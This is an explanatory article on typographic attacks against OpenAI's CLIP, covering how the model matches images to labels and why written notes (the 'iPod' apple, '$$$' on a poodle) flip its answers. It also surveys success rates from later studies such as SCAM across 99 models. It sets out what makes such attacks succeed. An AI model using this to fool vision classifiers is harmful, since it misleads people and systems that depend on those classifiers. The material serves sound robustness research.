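# Typographic attacks on CLIP and the multimodal neuron explanation

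## How CLIP matches an image to a written label

A typographic attack places written text in a scene or image so that a model names what is written instead of what the image shows. Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described the attack in March 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP. CLIP, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier, scores how well an image and a piece of text match. In the best-known case, it classified an apple as an iPod because a note on the apple read "iPod". The researchers attributed such errors to units inside the model that each respond to one concept in photographs, drawings and writing. They compared these units with nerve cells that neuroscientists had recorded in the human brain.

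CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. Most earlier image classifiers learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand. For ImageNet, the best-known collection of such pictures, more than 25,000 workers sorted 14 million images into 22,000 categories, and a standard ImageNet model can answer with only one of 1,000 categories. CLIP learned from text that already accompanies pictures on the web, and users can give it any categories in ordinary words. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the model matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network from 2015, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 learned from.

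### Two encoders and one training task

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The text encoder turns a text of at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a vector with the same number of entries, so a program can compare a picture with a text by the angle between their vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Once both vectors have been scaled to length one, the cosine is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries).

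Nothing makes the two networks agree at the outset. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, a textbook whose chapter on transformers covers CLIP, sets out the procedure: *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) has the model take a batch of N pairs and predict which of the N × N possible pairings really occurred. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. If u_i is the vector of image i, v_j the vector of text j, both of length one, and s a positive number that sets the scale, then the quantity that training minimises is

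$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for text i, out of all the images in the batch. Researchers call this kind of objective contrastive because a pair's score depends on how well it matches compared with the other pairs in the batch.

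CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, and for each image it had to pick out the one matching text in the batch. Each batch contained roughly a billion false pairings. Telling so many texts apart requires more than a rough idea of what a picture contains, but the loss formula doesn't specify which features of the picture the model should use. Any feature that helps identify the right text lowers the loss, including words visible in the picture when the caption repeats them.

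OpenAI first tried to train a model to write captions for images, but found this hard to scale. In its small- and medium-scale experiments, the contrastive objective was 4 to 10 times more efficient than captioning, measured by how well the model classified ImageNet pictures.

Other groups soon trained models in the same way. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, among the successors. It also lists several public datasets on which researchers have replicated CLIP. One of these, LAION-2B, holds two billion image-text pairs that its makers filtered with OpenAI's CLIP models. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B is therefore not fully independent of the original, which matters when the two share a weakness.

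### Classification from a list of labels

Although CLIP was not trained to sort pictures into named classes, a user can make it do so by treating each class name as a possible caption. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task itself. The method works as follows.

1. The user writes a list of candidate labels, usually in a short phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".
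2. The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector.
3. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each label's vector, and multiplies it by the scale s.
5. A function known as softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to one.

For a picture with vector x and labels with vectors t_1 to t_K, the probability of label k is

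$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s\cos(x,\,t_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s\cos(x,\,t_j)}}$$

This is the left-hand fraction of the training objective, with the user's labels in place of the other texts in the batch.

The scale s has a large effect on how confident CLIP appears. Training sets its value along with the rest of the model. According to the documentation page *zero shot classification*, s starts at 1/0.07, or about 14, in OpenCLIP and typically ends near 100. A reply to rsorbello in *Why is Cosine Similarity Scaled for Zero-Shot Image Classifcation?* adds that the original recipe caps it at 100.

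An example on OpenAI's code page, also titled *CLIP*, shows what the factor does. The model receives a diagram of CLIP's design and the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". It returns 99.3 percent for "a diagram" and less than half a percent for each animal. With s = 100, the formula implies that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog". Without the factor of 100, the same similarities would have given about 35, 33 and 33 percent. So a small shift in the picture's vector can be enough to change one confident answer to another.

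The probabilities also depend on which labels are listed. Softmax divides all the probability among them, and there is no "none of these" option unless the user adds one. Given a photograph of an apple and the labels "a dog" and "a cat", CLIP will still give one of them a higher probability, perhaps by a wide margin. OpenAI found a troubling case of this when it combined labels for people's race with terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3 percent of pictures of people aged 20 or under into the derogatory categories. When OpenAI added the label "child" and kept the same model and images, the figure fell to about 8.7 percent.

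Longer lists of labels also make the task harder. CLIP named celebrities correctly 59.2 percent of the time from 100 candidates and 43.3 percent of the time from 1,000. The wording of the labels affects accuracy too, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding a good wording sometimes takes trial and error.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is another way to get a classifier out of CLIP, and it doesn't use the text encoder. The experimenter runs labelled pictures through the image encoder, records the activations, and fits a simple classifier to them, commonly logistic regression. For each class, the probe learns one weight per number in the activation vector, while the image encoder stays unchanged. To classify a new picture, the probe multiplies the activations by each class's weights, adds up the products, and picks the class with the highest total.

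Zero-shot classification also multiplies the image vector by a set of weights for each class, but these weights come from the text encoder instead of labelled examples. In OpenAI's tests, a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 percent over the zero-shot method. It did no better on average on seven other datasets, chosen to test how well models handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that the classifier had partly learned patterns specific to ImageNet.

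Probes help show where a typographic attack takes effect. A probe does not use the text encoder, so if words in an image cause the probe to misclassify it, those words must have changed the image encoder's output.

### Two kinds of text

The candidate labels that a user types go to CLIP's text encoder as strings of characters. A word on a shop sign, a T-shirt or a paper note is part of the picture, so it reaches the image encoder as pixels, like everything else in the scene. No separate program finds and transcribes the writing. When researchers say that CLIP "reads", they mean that the image encoder's activations depend on what those pixels spell.

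CLIP combines the image and label vectors only at the end, in the dot product. The image encoder has no access to the list of labels, so it computes the same vector whether or not "iPod" is among them, and the text encoder has no access to the picture. A written note in the picture can therefore change the answer only by moving the image vector closer to some label's vector and away from others. The word on the note can become the answer only if the user has put that word, or something close to it in meaning, on the list.

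### Neurons, layers and attention heads

An image encoder processes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron, named by loose analogy with the nerve cell, is one unit of a layer. Its activation is a single number at each position in the image, high where the pattern the unit responds to is present and low where it is absent. Researchers have found a fairly regular progression across layers. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes how units in the early layers of image classifiers respond to colours or to edges at a certain angle, while units in later layers respond to whole categories of object.

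Goh and colleagues did most of their work on one model, RN50x4, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI enlarged about fourfold. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies one small filter at every position of the image and responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears. The final convolutional layer has about 2,560 neurons, each with a grid of activations. An attention layer then merges these grids into one vector. It weights each position by comparing it with the average over all positions, then takes the weighted sum. The network discards the information about where things are only at this step.

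Most later CLIP models use a vision transformer instead. This encoder cuts the image into square patches, 32 pixels wide in the version known as ViT-B/32, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, to collect information about the whole image. Attention heads move information between these vectors. For each vector, a head scores all the vectors for relevance, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each can learn to pick out something different. At the end, CLIP uses the class token to produce the vector it compares with the labels.

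Vision transformers also have neurons, in the parts of each layer that process each position separately. But attention heads do much of the computation, and they have no close counterpart in the convolutional layers of RN50x4. An explanation of single neurons in RN50x4 may therefore hold for a transformer, or it may miss the components that matter there. The vision transformer gave OpenAI a further threefold gain in computing efficiency over a standard ResNet, which was a clear reason to adopt it.

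Goh and colleagues fitted a probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that could use an average of only three neurons per class. The correct class was among the probe's top five predictions for 56.4 percent of images. That is poor by current standards but surprisingly good for so few neurons per class, and it suggests that single neurons in CLIP carry a lot of information about what a picture contains.

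### What OpenAI had already measured about reading

CLIP's ability to read was known before the attacks. Alec Radford, who developed the model, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. OpenAI published tests with CLIP on more than 30 datasets, some of which involved optical character recognition, the task of turning pictures of text into text. OpenAI highlighted this ability as one that standard ImageNet models do not learn.

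Zero-shot CLIP's results were uneven. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it got 88 percent right, compared with 99.75 percent for people. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that the model performs poorly on kinds of images its training data did not cover.

CLIP did better on tests that depended on the meaning of words. OpenAI took sentences from SST-2, a dataset for judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and rendered them as images. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors did as well as a simple language model that was given the text itself but ignored word order. CLIP was also competitive at detecting hateful memes, where much of the message usually lies in the caption across the picture, even though it had no transcript of the words. The image encoder was therefore capturing some of the text's meaning as well as its presence. OpenAI reported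 these results as a capability, and none of these tests checked whether CLIP would follow a written word or the object next to it when the two conflicted.

### Earlier attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described the classic form in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which the changes to the pixels are too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues designed a conspicuous sticker that anyone can print and place beside an object to make a classifier report, for example, a toaster. The same year, Athalye and colleagues produced entire adversarial objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier reliably took for a rifle, even as the viewpoint changed. In all three methods,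 a computer works out the pattern, usually by repeatedly calculating how each small change to the input would shift a network's output. A person sees an apparently unchanged photograph, a garish sticker or a turtle with odd markings, with no written words naming the wrong answer.

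## How a written note changes CLIP's answer

Alec Radford had already noticed that CLIP was learning to read. When the team found that the model was using written words to classify pictures, he proposed trying to mislead it with text. According to the contribution notes of Goh and colleagues, Chelsea Voss confirmed that the attacks were real, using both linear probes and zero-shot classification. She also found "in-the-wild" attacks on the zero-shot classifier and wrote the part of the paper about typographic attacks.

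The paper presents the attack as a consequence of its findings about neurons. The researchers describe units that react strongly to text, then ask whether handwriting alone could fool the model. According to the contribution notes, Radford's proposal had a simpler origin in the observation that text in a picture was affecting CLIP's answers. The two accounts are compatible, but a written note could change CLIP's answer exactly as described even if single neurons turned out to have little to do with it.

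### Objects with the wrong label

In the first tests, the researchers put wrong handwritten labels on several household objects and checked how CLIP's choice among the 1,000 ImageNet classes changed. The best-known example is an apple, which CLIP correctly classified as a Granny Smith when it had no label. When the researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" to it, CLIP answered "iPod" with near certainty, according to Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment work. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident about the labelled apple than about the plain one.

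Goh and colleagues wrote that labels like this "often" change the classification, which implies that some failed. A note also hides part of the object, and that alone could lower CLIP's confidence in the right answer. But it wouldn't explain why the new answer matches the word on the note.

The researchers also printed words over existing photographs. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. Other labels received small shares, including "weasel" with 0.5 percent and "hamster" and "remote control" with 0.4 percent each.

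"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" lists CLIP's most probable labels for a photograph of a chihuahua before and after a program wrote "pizza" on it in eight fixed places.

| Label | Photograph alone | With "pizza" written eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 1.9% or less | 83.7% |
| Chihuahua | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Miniature Pinscher | 14.3% | 0.3% or less |
| French Bulldog | 7.3% | 0.5% |
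| Italian Greyhound | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Boston Terrier | 1.9% or less | 0.6% |

Before the word was added, nearly all the model's most probable labels were dogs, though no breed clearly led. With the word added, "pretzel" and "broccoli" also appeared among the most probable labels, at 2 and 1.2 percent. The word seems to have raised the scores of other foods as well as pizza.

Text can change CLIP's answer without naming the wrong class. When researchers put dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI attributed this to a unit it called the finance neuron, which responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The word "meow" made CLIP classify many unrelated photographs as Siamese cats. Neither string appears in the name of the class it produced, so CLIP must have learned to associate the text with the thing, and can't simply have matched letters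 to a label.

Noever and Noever (2021), working outside OpenAI, repeated the attack within the month in *Reading Isn't Believing*. They wrote "bee" on a picture of a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP answered "bee", in one case with more than 98 percent confidence. They then varied the text and the pictures, and several of their attempts failed.

The size of the letters seemed to matter. The word "bike" in small letters over a Ford Model T lowered CLIP's confidence but left its top answer unchanged, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" changed it. Those two labels also matched classes on the list, which "bike" did not, so size may not be the only reason. Clutter also mattered. The words "meat loaf" over an empty crossword grid changed the answer from "crossword puzzle" to "meat loaf", but when other words filled the background, the attack needed letters large enough to stand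 out. In another set of pictures, black letters changed the answer but red letters did not.

The effect of spelling was less consistent. Writing "beetle" on the apple also produced "bee". The two words are related in meaning, but they also share their first three letters, so the example doesn't show whether CLIP was using meaning or spelling. Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make CLIP follow the picture instead of the text, yet misspelled labels on a stylised golf ball still misled the model.

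Whether a written label changes CLIP's answer depends partly on the list of classes. CLIP still answered "purse" for a picture of a purse with "bag" written on it, but labels for a sleeping bag, a punching bag and a plastic bag each changed the answer. The word "bag" also describes a purse, whereas each longer label names a different class. Noever and Noever made all these pictures by hand and reported them as single examples. The failures suggest that size, colour, clutter and spelling can each matter, but we can't tell from them how often.

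### How a small shift produces a confident answer

A small shift in the picture's vector can turn one confident answer into another, and the apple makes a convenient example. Suppose a user offers CLIP only two labels, "apple" and "iPod", and the scale s is 100. If c_apple and c_iPod are the cosine similarities between the picture and the two labels, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p(\text{iPod}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(c_{\text{iPod}}-c_{\text{apple}})}}$$

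The answer depends only on the difference between the two cosines. The following values are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Picture | Cosine with "apple" | Cosine with "iPod" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 0.27 | 0.22 | 99.3% apple |
| Apple with the note | 0.25 | 0.30 | 99.3% iPod |

For the plain apple, the difference is 0.05 in favour of "apple". Multiplying by 100 gives 5, and e to the power of 5 is about 148, so "apple" is about 148 times as probable as "iPod". Its probability is therefore 148/149, or 99.3 percent. With the note, the difference is 0.05 in favour of "iPod", so "iPod" gets 99.3 percent instead.

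The note changes the angles between the vectors only slightly. The angle between the picture's vector and the vector for "apple", the right label, grows by about one degree, from about 74.3 to about 75.5 degrees. The picture's angle with "iPod", the wrong label, shrinks by about five degrees, from about 77.3 to about 72.5 degrees.

The answer flips where the two cosines are equal, and confidence rises quickly on either side. A difference of 0.01 between them gives 73 percent confidence, 0.02 gives 88 percent, and 0.05 gives 99.3 percent.

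In the example, the score for "apple" hardly changes, and the note works mostly by creating a strong match with "iPod". CLIP would also give "iPod" 99.3 percent if the cosine with "apple" stayed at 0.27 and the cosine with "iPod" rose to 0.32. We therefore can't infer from a confident wrong answer whether the picture's vector has lost its information about the apple.

With more than two labels, the ratio between any two probabilities still depends only on those two labels:

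$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{s\,(c_a-c_b)}$$

For the meerkat picture, CLIP assigned "iPod" about 480 times the probability of "meerkat". If it used zero-shot classification with a scale of 100, the picture's cosine similarity to "iPod" was only about 0.06 higher than to "meerkat".

### Comparison with adversarial patches

Goh and colleagues compared typographic attacks with the printed patches and 3D objects that earlier researchers had used against image classifiers. They considered typographic attacks weaker in one respect, because they believed the attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. But they also considered them stronger, because the attacks need no computation or access to the model, so anyone who can write, including a six-year-old, can carry one out.

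To make an adversarial patch, an attacker needs a program to compute the pattern, and typically a network whose internal weights are available. For a typographic attack, the attacker writes a word and attaches it to the object. Security researchers call this a black-box attack because it works without any knowledge of the model's internals, though the attacker does need some idea of which labels the user has listed.

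The OpenAI team found the text for its attacks on piggy banks, waste containers and Siamese cats by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular strings. For the attacks with "iPod", "pizza", "rifle", "radio", "shark" and "library", the team tried short ImageNet class names and kept the ones that worked. Someone without the model's weights could also find attacks by trial and error, provided that they could submit pictures and see the answers. The best attacks succeeded on 97 percent of test pictures, which the researchers considered competitive with the published results for adversarial patches, although those came from a different model.

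OpenAI showed that CLIP contains multimodal neurons and that written words mislead it, but this does not establish that only models with such neurons are vulnerable. To tell whether the vulnerability comes from the neurons or from the ability to read, the team would have needed to test a model that reads but has no multimodal neurons, and it reported no such test.

The narrower claim that a model has to be able to read has better support. Noever and Noever also tested their pictures on ResNeXt, a conventional image classifier that never learned from captions. Written words can confuse such a model, but their meaning doesn't affect its answer. In one picture of lettering, ResNeXt treated parts of the letters as shapes and suggested "sunglass" and "loupe" (a small magnifying glass), both with low confidence.

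In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort compared written labels with changes to individual pixels. He wrote class names by hand on paper, cropped out pictures of the words, and pasted them onto photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In his first test, every label named the correct class. The labels corrected all of zero-shot CLIP's mistakes, raising its accuracy from 87.37 percent to 100 percent.

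Fort then used a classic attack on the labelled pictures, making computed pixel changes too small for a person to notice. CLIP gave the wrong answer even with the correct sticker in place. A second sticker with the correct word restored the right answer, and another round of pixel changes made CLIP wrong again. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the most recent attack always decided the result, so neither kind was stronger overall, contrary to Fort's title.

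Fort tested whether the pixel changes had made the sticker unreadable to CLIP by allowing changes only on the sticker, and then only outside it. He also copied altered stickers onto other pictures. Shah found no clear pattern in the results. Fort needed the model's weights to make the pixel changes but only a pen to make the stickers.

### Whether CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod

In the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah accepted the result but thought people overstated it when they said that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. He pointed out that CLIP receives a picture of an apple with a piece of paper that says "iPod", and has to complete a caption such as "an image of" with one ImageNet class. No class means "an apple with a note on it", so CLIP may represent both the apple and the note correctly and still have to choose between them.

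CLIP's training makes this interpretation plausible, because the model never learned that an object should count for more than the writing on it. If someone posted a photograph of the labelled apple, the caption might well mention the iPod. "Granny Smith" is the right answer only because the experimenter decided to ask about the fruit.

In a comment on the newsletter, the writer Gwern Branwen went further, saying that the problem had already been solved and that these were attacks only "in the most generous interpretation possible", since CLIP can tell the difference. He thought that CLIP deserved credit for reading the note. He also argued that a single class name is a poor prompt. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer", a breed of dog in one collection of pet photographs, can also mean an athlete. CLIP's developers had found that adding a phrase such as "a photograph of a" before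 the class name could help.

Branwen linked to a Twitter thread and a YouTube video in which people had tried changing the text labels. The next issue of the Alignment Newsletter credited the thread to Noa Nabeshima and reported that better wording "significantly reduces" the errors. Shah took this as confirmation that CLIP "knows" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. He gave neither the exact wordings nor any error rates, so it is hard to say how much rewording helped.

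An example with invented numbers shows why rewording could work. Suppose the labelled apple has the same cosines as before, 0.25 with "apple" and 0.30 with "iPod", and the user adds a third label, "an apple with a note that says iPod", whose cosine with the picture is 0.33. With a scale of 100, the new label receives about 95 percent, "iPod" about 5 percent, and "apple" almost nothing. The user has changed only the list of labels, not the picture's vector, as OpenAI did when it added "child" to its list of derogatory labels.

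However, the third label could win even if the picture's vector contained no information about the apple, because the label includes the word "iPod" and mentions a note. A fairer test would also include the label "a banana with a note that says iPod". If CLIP clearly preferred the apple version, the vector would have to contain information about the fruit. Shah's summary doesn't mention such a comparison.

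The chihuahua figures offer some indirect evidence that much of what the model had extracted about the dog survived, even though "pizza" received most of the probability. The ratio between two labels' probabilities is useful here because it doesn't depend on a third label's probability. Before the researchers added "pizza", the model gave "Chihuahua" about 2.4 times the probability of "French Bulldog". Afterwards the ratio was about 3, and "Chihuahua" was still the most probable breed.

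But the text also changed the relative probabilities of the dog breeds somewhat. "Miniature Pinscher" had been nearly as probable as "Chihuahua", and afterwards it was at most a fifth as probable. "Boston Terrier" rose relative to the other breeds. This may be partly because the letters covered parts of the dog. On this one example, Shah's view looks largely right, except that the note does affect the model's information about the object.

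The linear probes that Voss tested gave Goh and colleagues a partial answer to the objection. These probes have no prompt, but written words still changed their answers, so a poor choice of prompt can't be the whole cause.

Shah's main point still applies to the probes, because they also force a choice. An ImageNet probe has to pick one of 1,000 classes, and again none of them means "an apple with a note". Training may even make the error more likely. The probe learns from ordinary photographs, in which the word "iPod" probably appears more often on or near an iPod than on an apple. If a feature in the image encoder responds both to iPods and to their name, relying on it would help the probe classify those photographs.

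OpenAI's researchers also compared CLIP's errors to the Stroop effect, the difficulty people have in naming the colour of a printed word when the word spells a different colour. They showed CLIP such words and had it identify the colour by zero-shot classification. Its error rate was very high. People can compensate by taking longer, but CLIP always does the same amount of computation. Because the task was specifically about colour, the result counts somewhat against the idea that ambiguous questions explain all of CLIP's errors, though how much depends on how clearly the labels referred to the colour of the letters and not the colour they spelled.

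If the image encoder represents the object and the note separately, there are at least two ways to reduce the errors. One is to write better labels, as Nabeshima did. This suits a user who expects notes in the pictures and knows roughly which words they will contain. It is less practical when an attacker can choose any word, because a label for every pairing of an ImageNet object with a wrong class name would add 999,000 entries to the list and still miss associations such as "$$$".

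The other is further training. In *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) reported on an interview that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave to Fortune about the wrong associations the team had found in CLIP, including the dollar signs. Sutskever thought that a relatively small number of extra examples, designed to break a particular association, could correct it. For the apple, these might be photographs of objects with misleading notes, each paired with the object's name. Such examples could teach the model whether the user is asking about the object or the note, which its original training left open.

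## How often the attack succeeds, and on which models

The labelled apple shows that a note can change CLIP's answer, but measuring how often this happens takes more than a handful of household objects. Labelling objects by hand is impractical for a large test, so Goh and colleagues wrote a program to add the words to photographs. Later researchers tested handwritten labels again, with many more photographs and models.

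### OpenAI's automated test

The program wrote each text eight times across a photograph, in one font and at fixed positions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They ran it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and had RN50x4 classify the results. Without the text, the model classified 74.2 percent of the photographs correctly. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the target class ranked first among the 1,000 labels and had not already ranked first without the text. The photograph of a chihuahua that CLIP classified as a pizza is an example of this set-up.

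With linear probes as the classifiers, four of the texts had these success rates:

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The area covered by the text doesn't explain the differences in success rate. "Meow" changed slightly more of the picture than "trash" but succeeded less than half as often. The choice of target class probably matters more. ImageNet has three classes of shark and five of domestic cat, so if "meow" made CLIP answer "Persian cat", the researchers would have counted a failure. Similarly, dollar signs suit both a piggy bank and a cash machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

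None of these four texts reached the researchers' best success rate of 97 percent, with about 7 percent of the pixels changed. That figure must come from another text, such as "iPod" or "pizza", or from zero-shot classification. The researchers chose texts that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

A success rate of 95.4 percent also doesn't mean that the text overturned 95.4 percent of the model's correct answers, because the model had already misclassified about a quarter of the photographs. Let A be the share of photographs it classified correctly before the attack and S the success rate. At most 1 − A of the successes can come from photographs that it had already got wrong, so

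$$\frac{S-(1-A)}{A}\;\le\;\text{share of correct answers overturned}\;\le\;\frac{S}{A}$$

with an upper limit of 1. For "trash", the lower bound is (0.954 − 0.258)/0.742, or about 94 percent, so almost no correct answer survived. For "$$$", the share lies somewhere between 14 and 49 percent. These bounds still leave out photographs for which the text produced a wrong answer other than the target.

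### What the effect depends on

Noever and Noever tested cases less favourable to the attacker than eight printed copies of a well-chosen word. They varied size, colour, clutter and spelling, as well as the position and style of the letters. One of their pictures was based on *Charlotte's Web*, a children's book about a spider that spells out words. The lettering was towards the edge, and CLIP still recognised the spider with 81 percent confidence.

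Capital letters and decorated fonts made no significant difference to the labels on the Model T, but some unusual lettering stopped CLIP from reading the word. When Noever and Noever spelled "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web". They also wrote "maze" in a series of fonts that looked increasingly like a maze. CLIP recognised the word in the simpler fonts but answered "web site" for the most elaborate one.

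The attack also seems to work better when the picture shows its object less clearly. Noever and Noever tilted a gymnast's horizontal bar by 45 degrees, and CLIP called it a ladle, with low confidence. Adding the word "joystick" was then enough to change the answer. They said CLIP tends to "read first, look later", but their failed attacks don't fit a fixed order. In their examples, the text and the rest of the picture both seem to influence the answer, and the attack fails when the text is small, hard to read or far from the centre.

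Stanislav Fort's experiments also show this competition. Stickers naming the correct class corrected all of CLIP's mistakes on CIFAR-10. This success rate is higher than any in OpenAI's test, but Fort's conditions made success easier. There were only ten possible answers, and the pictures are 32 pixels wide, so the object is often hard to make out and a sticker fills much of the frame. The correct class may also have been a close second already. *Pixels still beat text* gives examples of stickers with a wrong word, but no overall success rate. In one example, the word "truck" on a picture of a cat shifted the answer only part of the way.

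In one test, Fort took a picture of a bird that CLIP classified as a deer because of a sticker, and computed pixel changes to make CLIP answer "automobile" instead. "Automobile" reached 98 percent when he allowed changes anywhere in the picture, and 96 percent when he allowed them only outside the sticker. The same amount of change often failed when he confined it to the sticker. Fort concluded that CLIP's response to the sticker was less fragile than its response to the rest of the picture, though he said the sticker's small area could be the reason.

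In another picture of a bird, changes to the sticker raised the probability of "bird" but did not produce the answer Fort was aiming for. He thought the changes had made the word harder to read and so weakened its influence. If he was right, the picture's vector had kept some information about the bird all along.

### Handwritten notes and 99 models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect of real notes on a much larger scale. Nine people with nine different phones photographed objects in homes, shops and traffic. They placed a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word next to each object. The collection has 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, with 206 different words or phrases. Some of these, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter to a self-driving car. The largest earlier collection of this kind had 1,000 photographs but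 only 100 objects and 100 words.

The group made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they typed the same word onto the blank note in a standard font. This test is better controlled than the one with the apple because the blank and written notes add the same piece of paper to the scene, so any difference between their results must come from the writing.

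In a zero-shot test, each model chose between two labels, the name of the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average about 26 percentage points lower with handwritten notes than with blank ones, and about 36 points lower with typed notes.

The average hides large differences, as this selection shows:

| Model | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten | Typed |
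|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L-14, 336-pixel input | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L-14 | CommonPool, extra large | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B-32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| ViT-B-16 SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

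OpenAI's three models scored well below 50 percent with handwritten notes. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have chosen the word on the note for 60 to 66 percent of the photographs. The other models in the table usually named the object, but they also made many more mistakes than they did with blank notes.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2021. Westerhoff and colleagues gave the models only two labels to choose from, one of which was always the written word, and this makes the attack easier. In other ways their test is harder for an attacker, because each photograph contains one note instead of eight overlaid words, and they didn't select the words for their effect on CLIP. Even so, words in ordinary handwriting misled the original models more than half the time.

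Westerhoff and colleagues' figures for CLIP-type models suggest that typed attacks are stronger than handwritten ones, although the researchers describe the two as equally effective. Among the models that scored over 90 percent with blank notes, handwriting caused an error on about 359 of the photographs on average, and typed text on about 495. Typed text also worked on 341 of the 359. The 2021 test, which used printed text, may therefore overstate what a handwritten note would achieve.

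Accuracy also fell steadily as the note took up more of the picture, which supports what Noever and Noever had seen in single examples.

### Training data, model size and patch size

Westerhoff and colleagues tested three ViT-L-14 models that have the same design but different training data. With handwritten notes, the model trained on OpenAI's data scored 40.1 percent, the one trained on LAION-2B 62.5 percent, and the one trained on CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, 74.7 percent. Training data can evidently change the score by more than 30 points. OpenAI never published its 400 million pairs, so outsiders can't check what in them had this effect.

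The open datasets are easier to compare because the OpenCLIP team trained the same ViT-B-16 model on many of them, including several differently filtered versions of CommonPool.

| Training data for ViT-B-16 | Accuracy with handwritten notes |
|---|---|
| CommonPool large, captions that match ImageNet classes | 91.8% |
| CommonPool large, pictures that match ImageNet classes | 91.0% |
| CommonPool large, unfiltered | 88.7% |
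| DataComp large | 80.1% |
| CommonPool large, filtered by CLIP score | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| DataComp extra large | 68.4% |

Training on data filtered by CLIP score gave results almost 18 points worse than training on unfiltered data. The filter uses OpenAI's ViT-L-14 to score how similar each picture is to its caption, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Text easily misleads that model, and Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the filter passes the weakness on. A picture that contains the words of its own caption would probably score well, so the filter would tend to keep it. LAION-2B, which its makers also filtered with OpenAI's models, is near the bottom of the table too.

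However, resistance to notes isn't always a sign of a better model, because a model may resist them only because it can't read them. The two DataComp models had the same architecture, but the one trained on the larger collection was nearly 12 points more vulnerable, perhaps because it had learned to read better. We can't tell from these scores alone whether a model with a high score reads the note and discounts it or fails to read it.

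Architecture had a smaller effect. Among OpenAI's own models, vision transformers averaged 43.6 percent accuracy and ResNets, the family that includes RN50x4, averaged 35.8 percent. The transformers were still wrong more often than right, so an explanation of the attack can't depend on features unique to convolutional networks.

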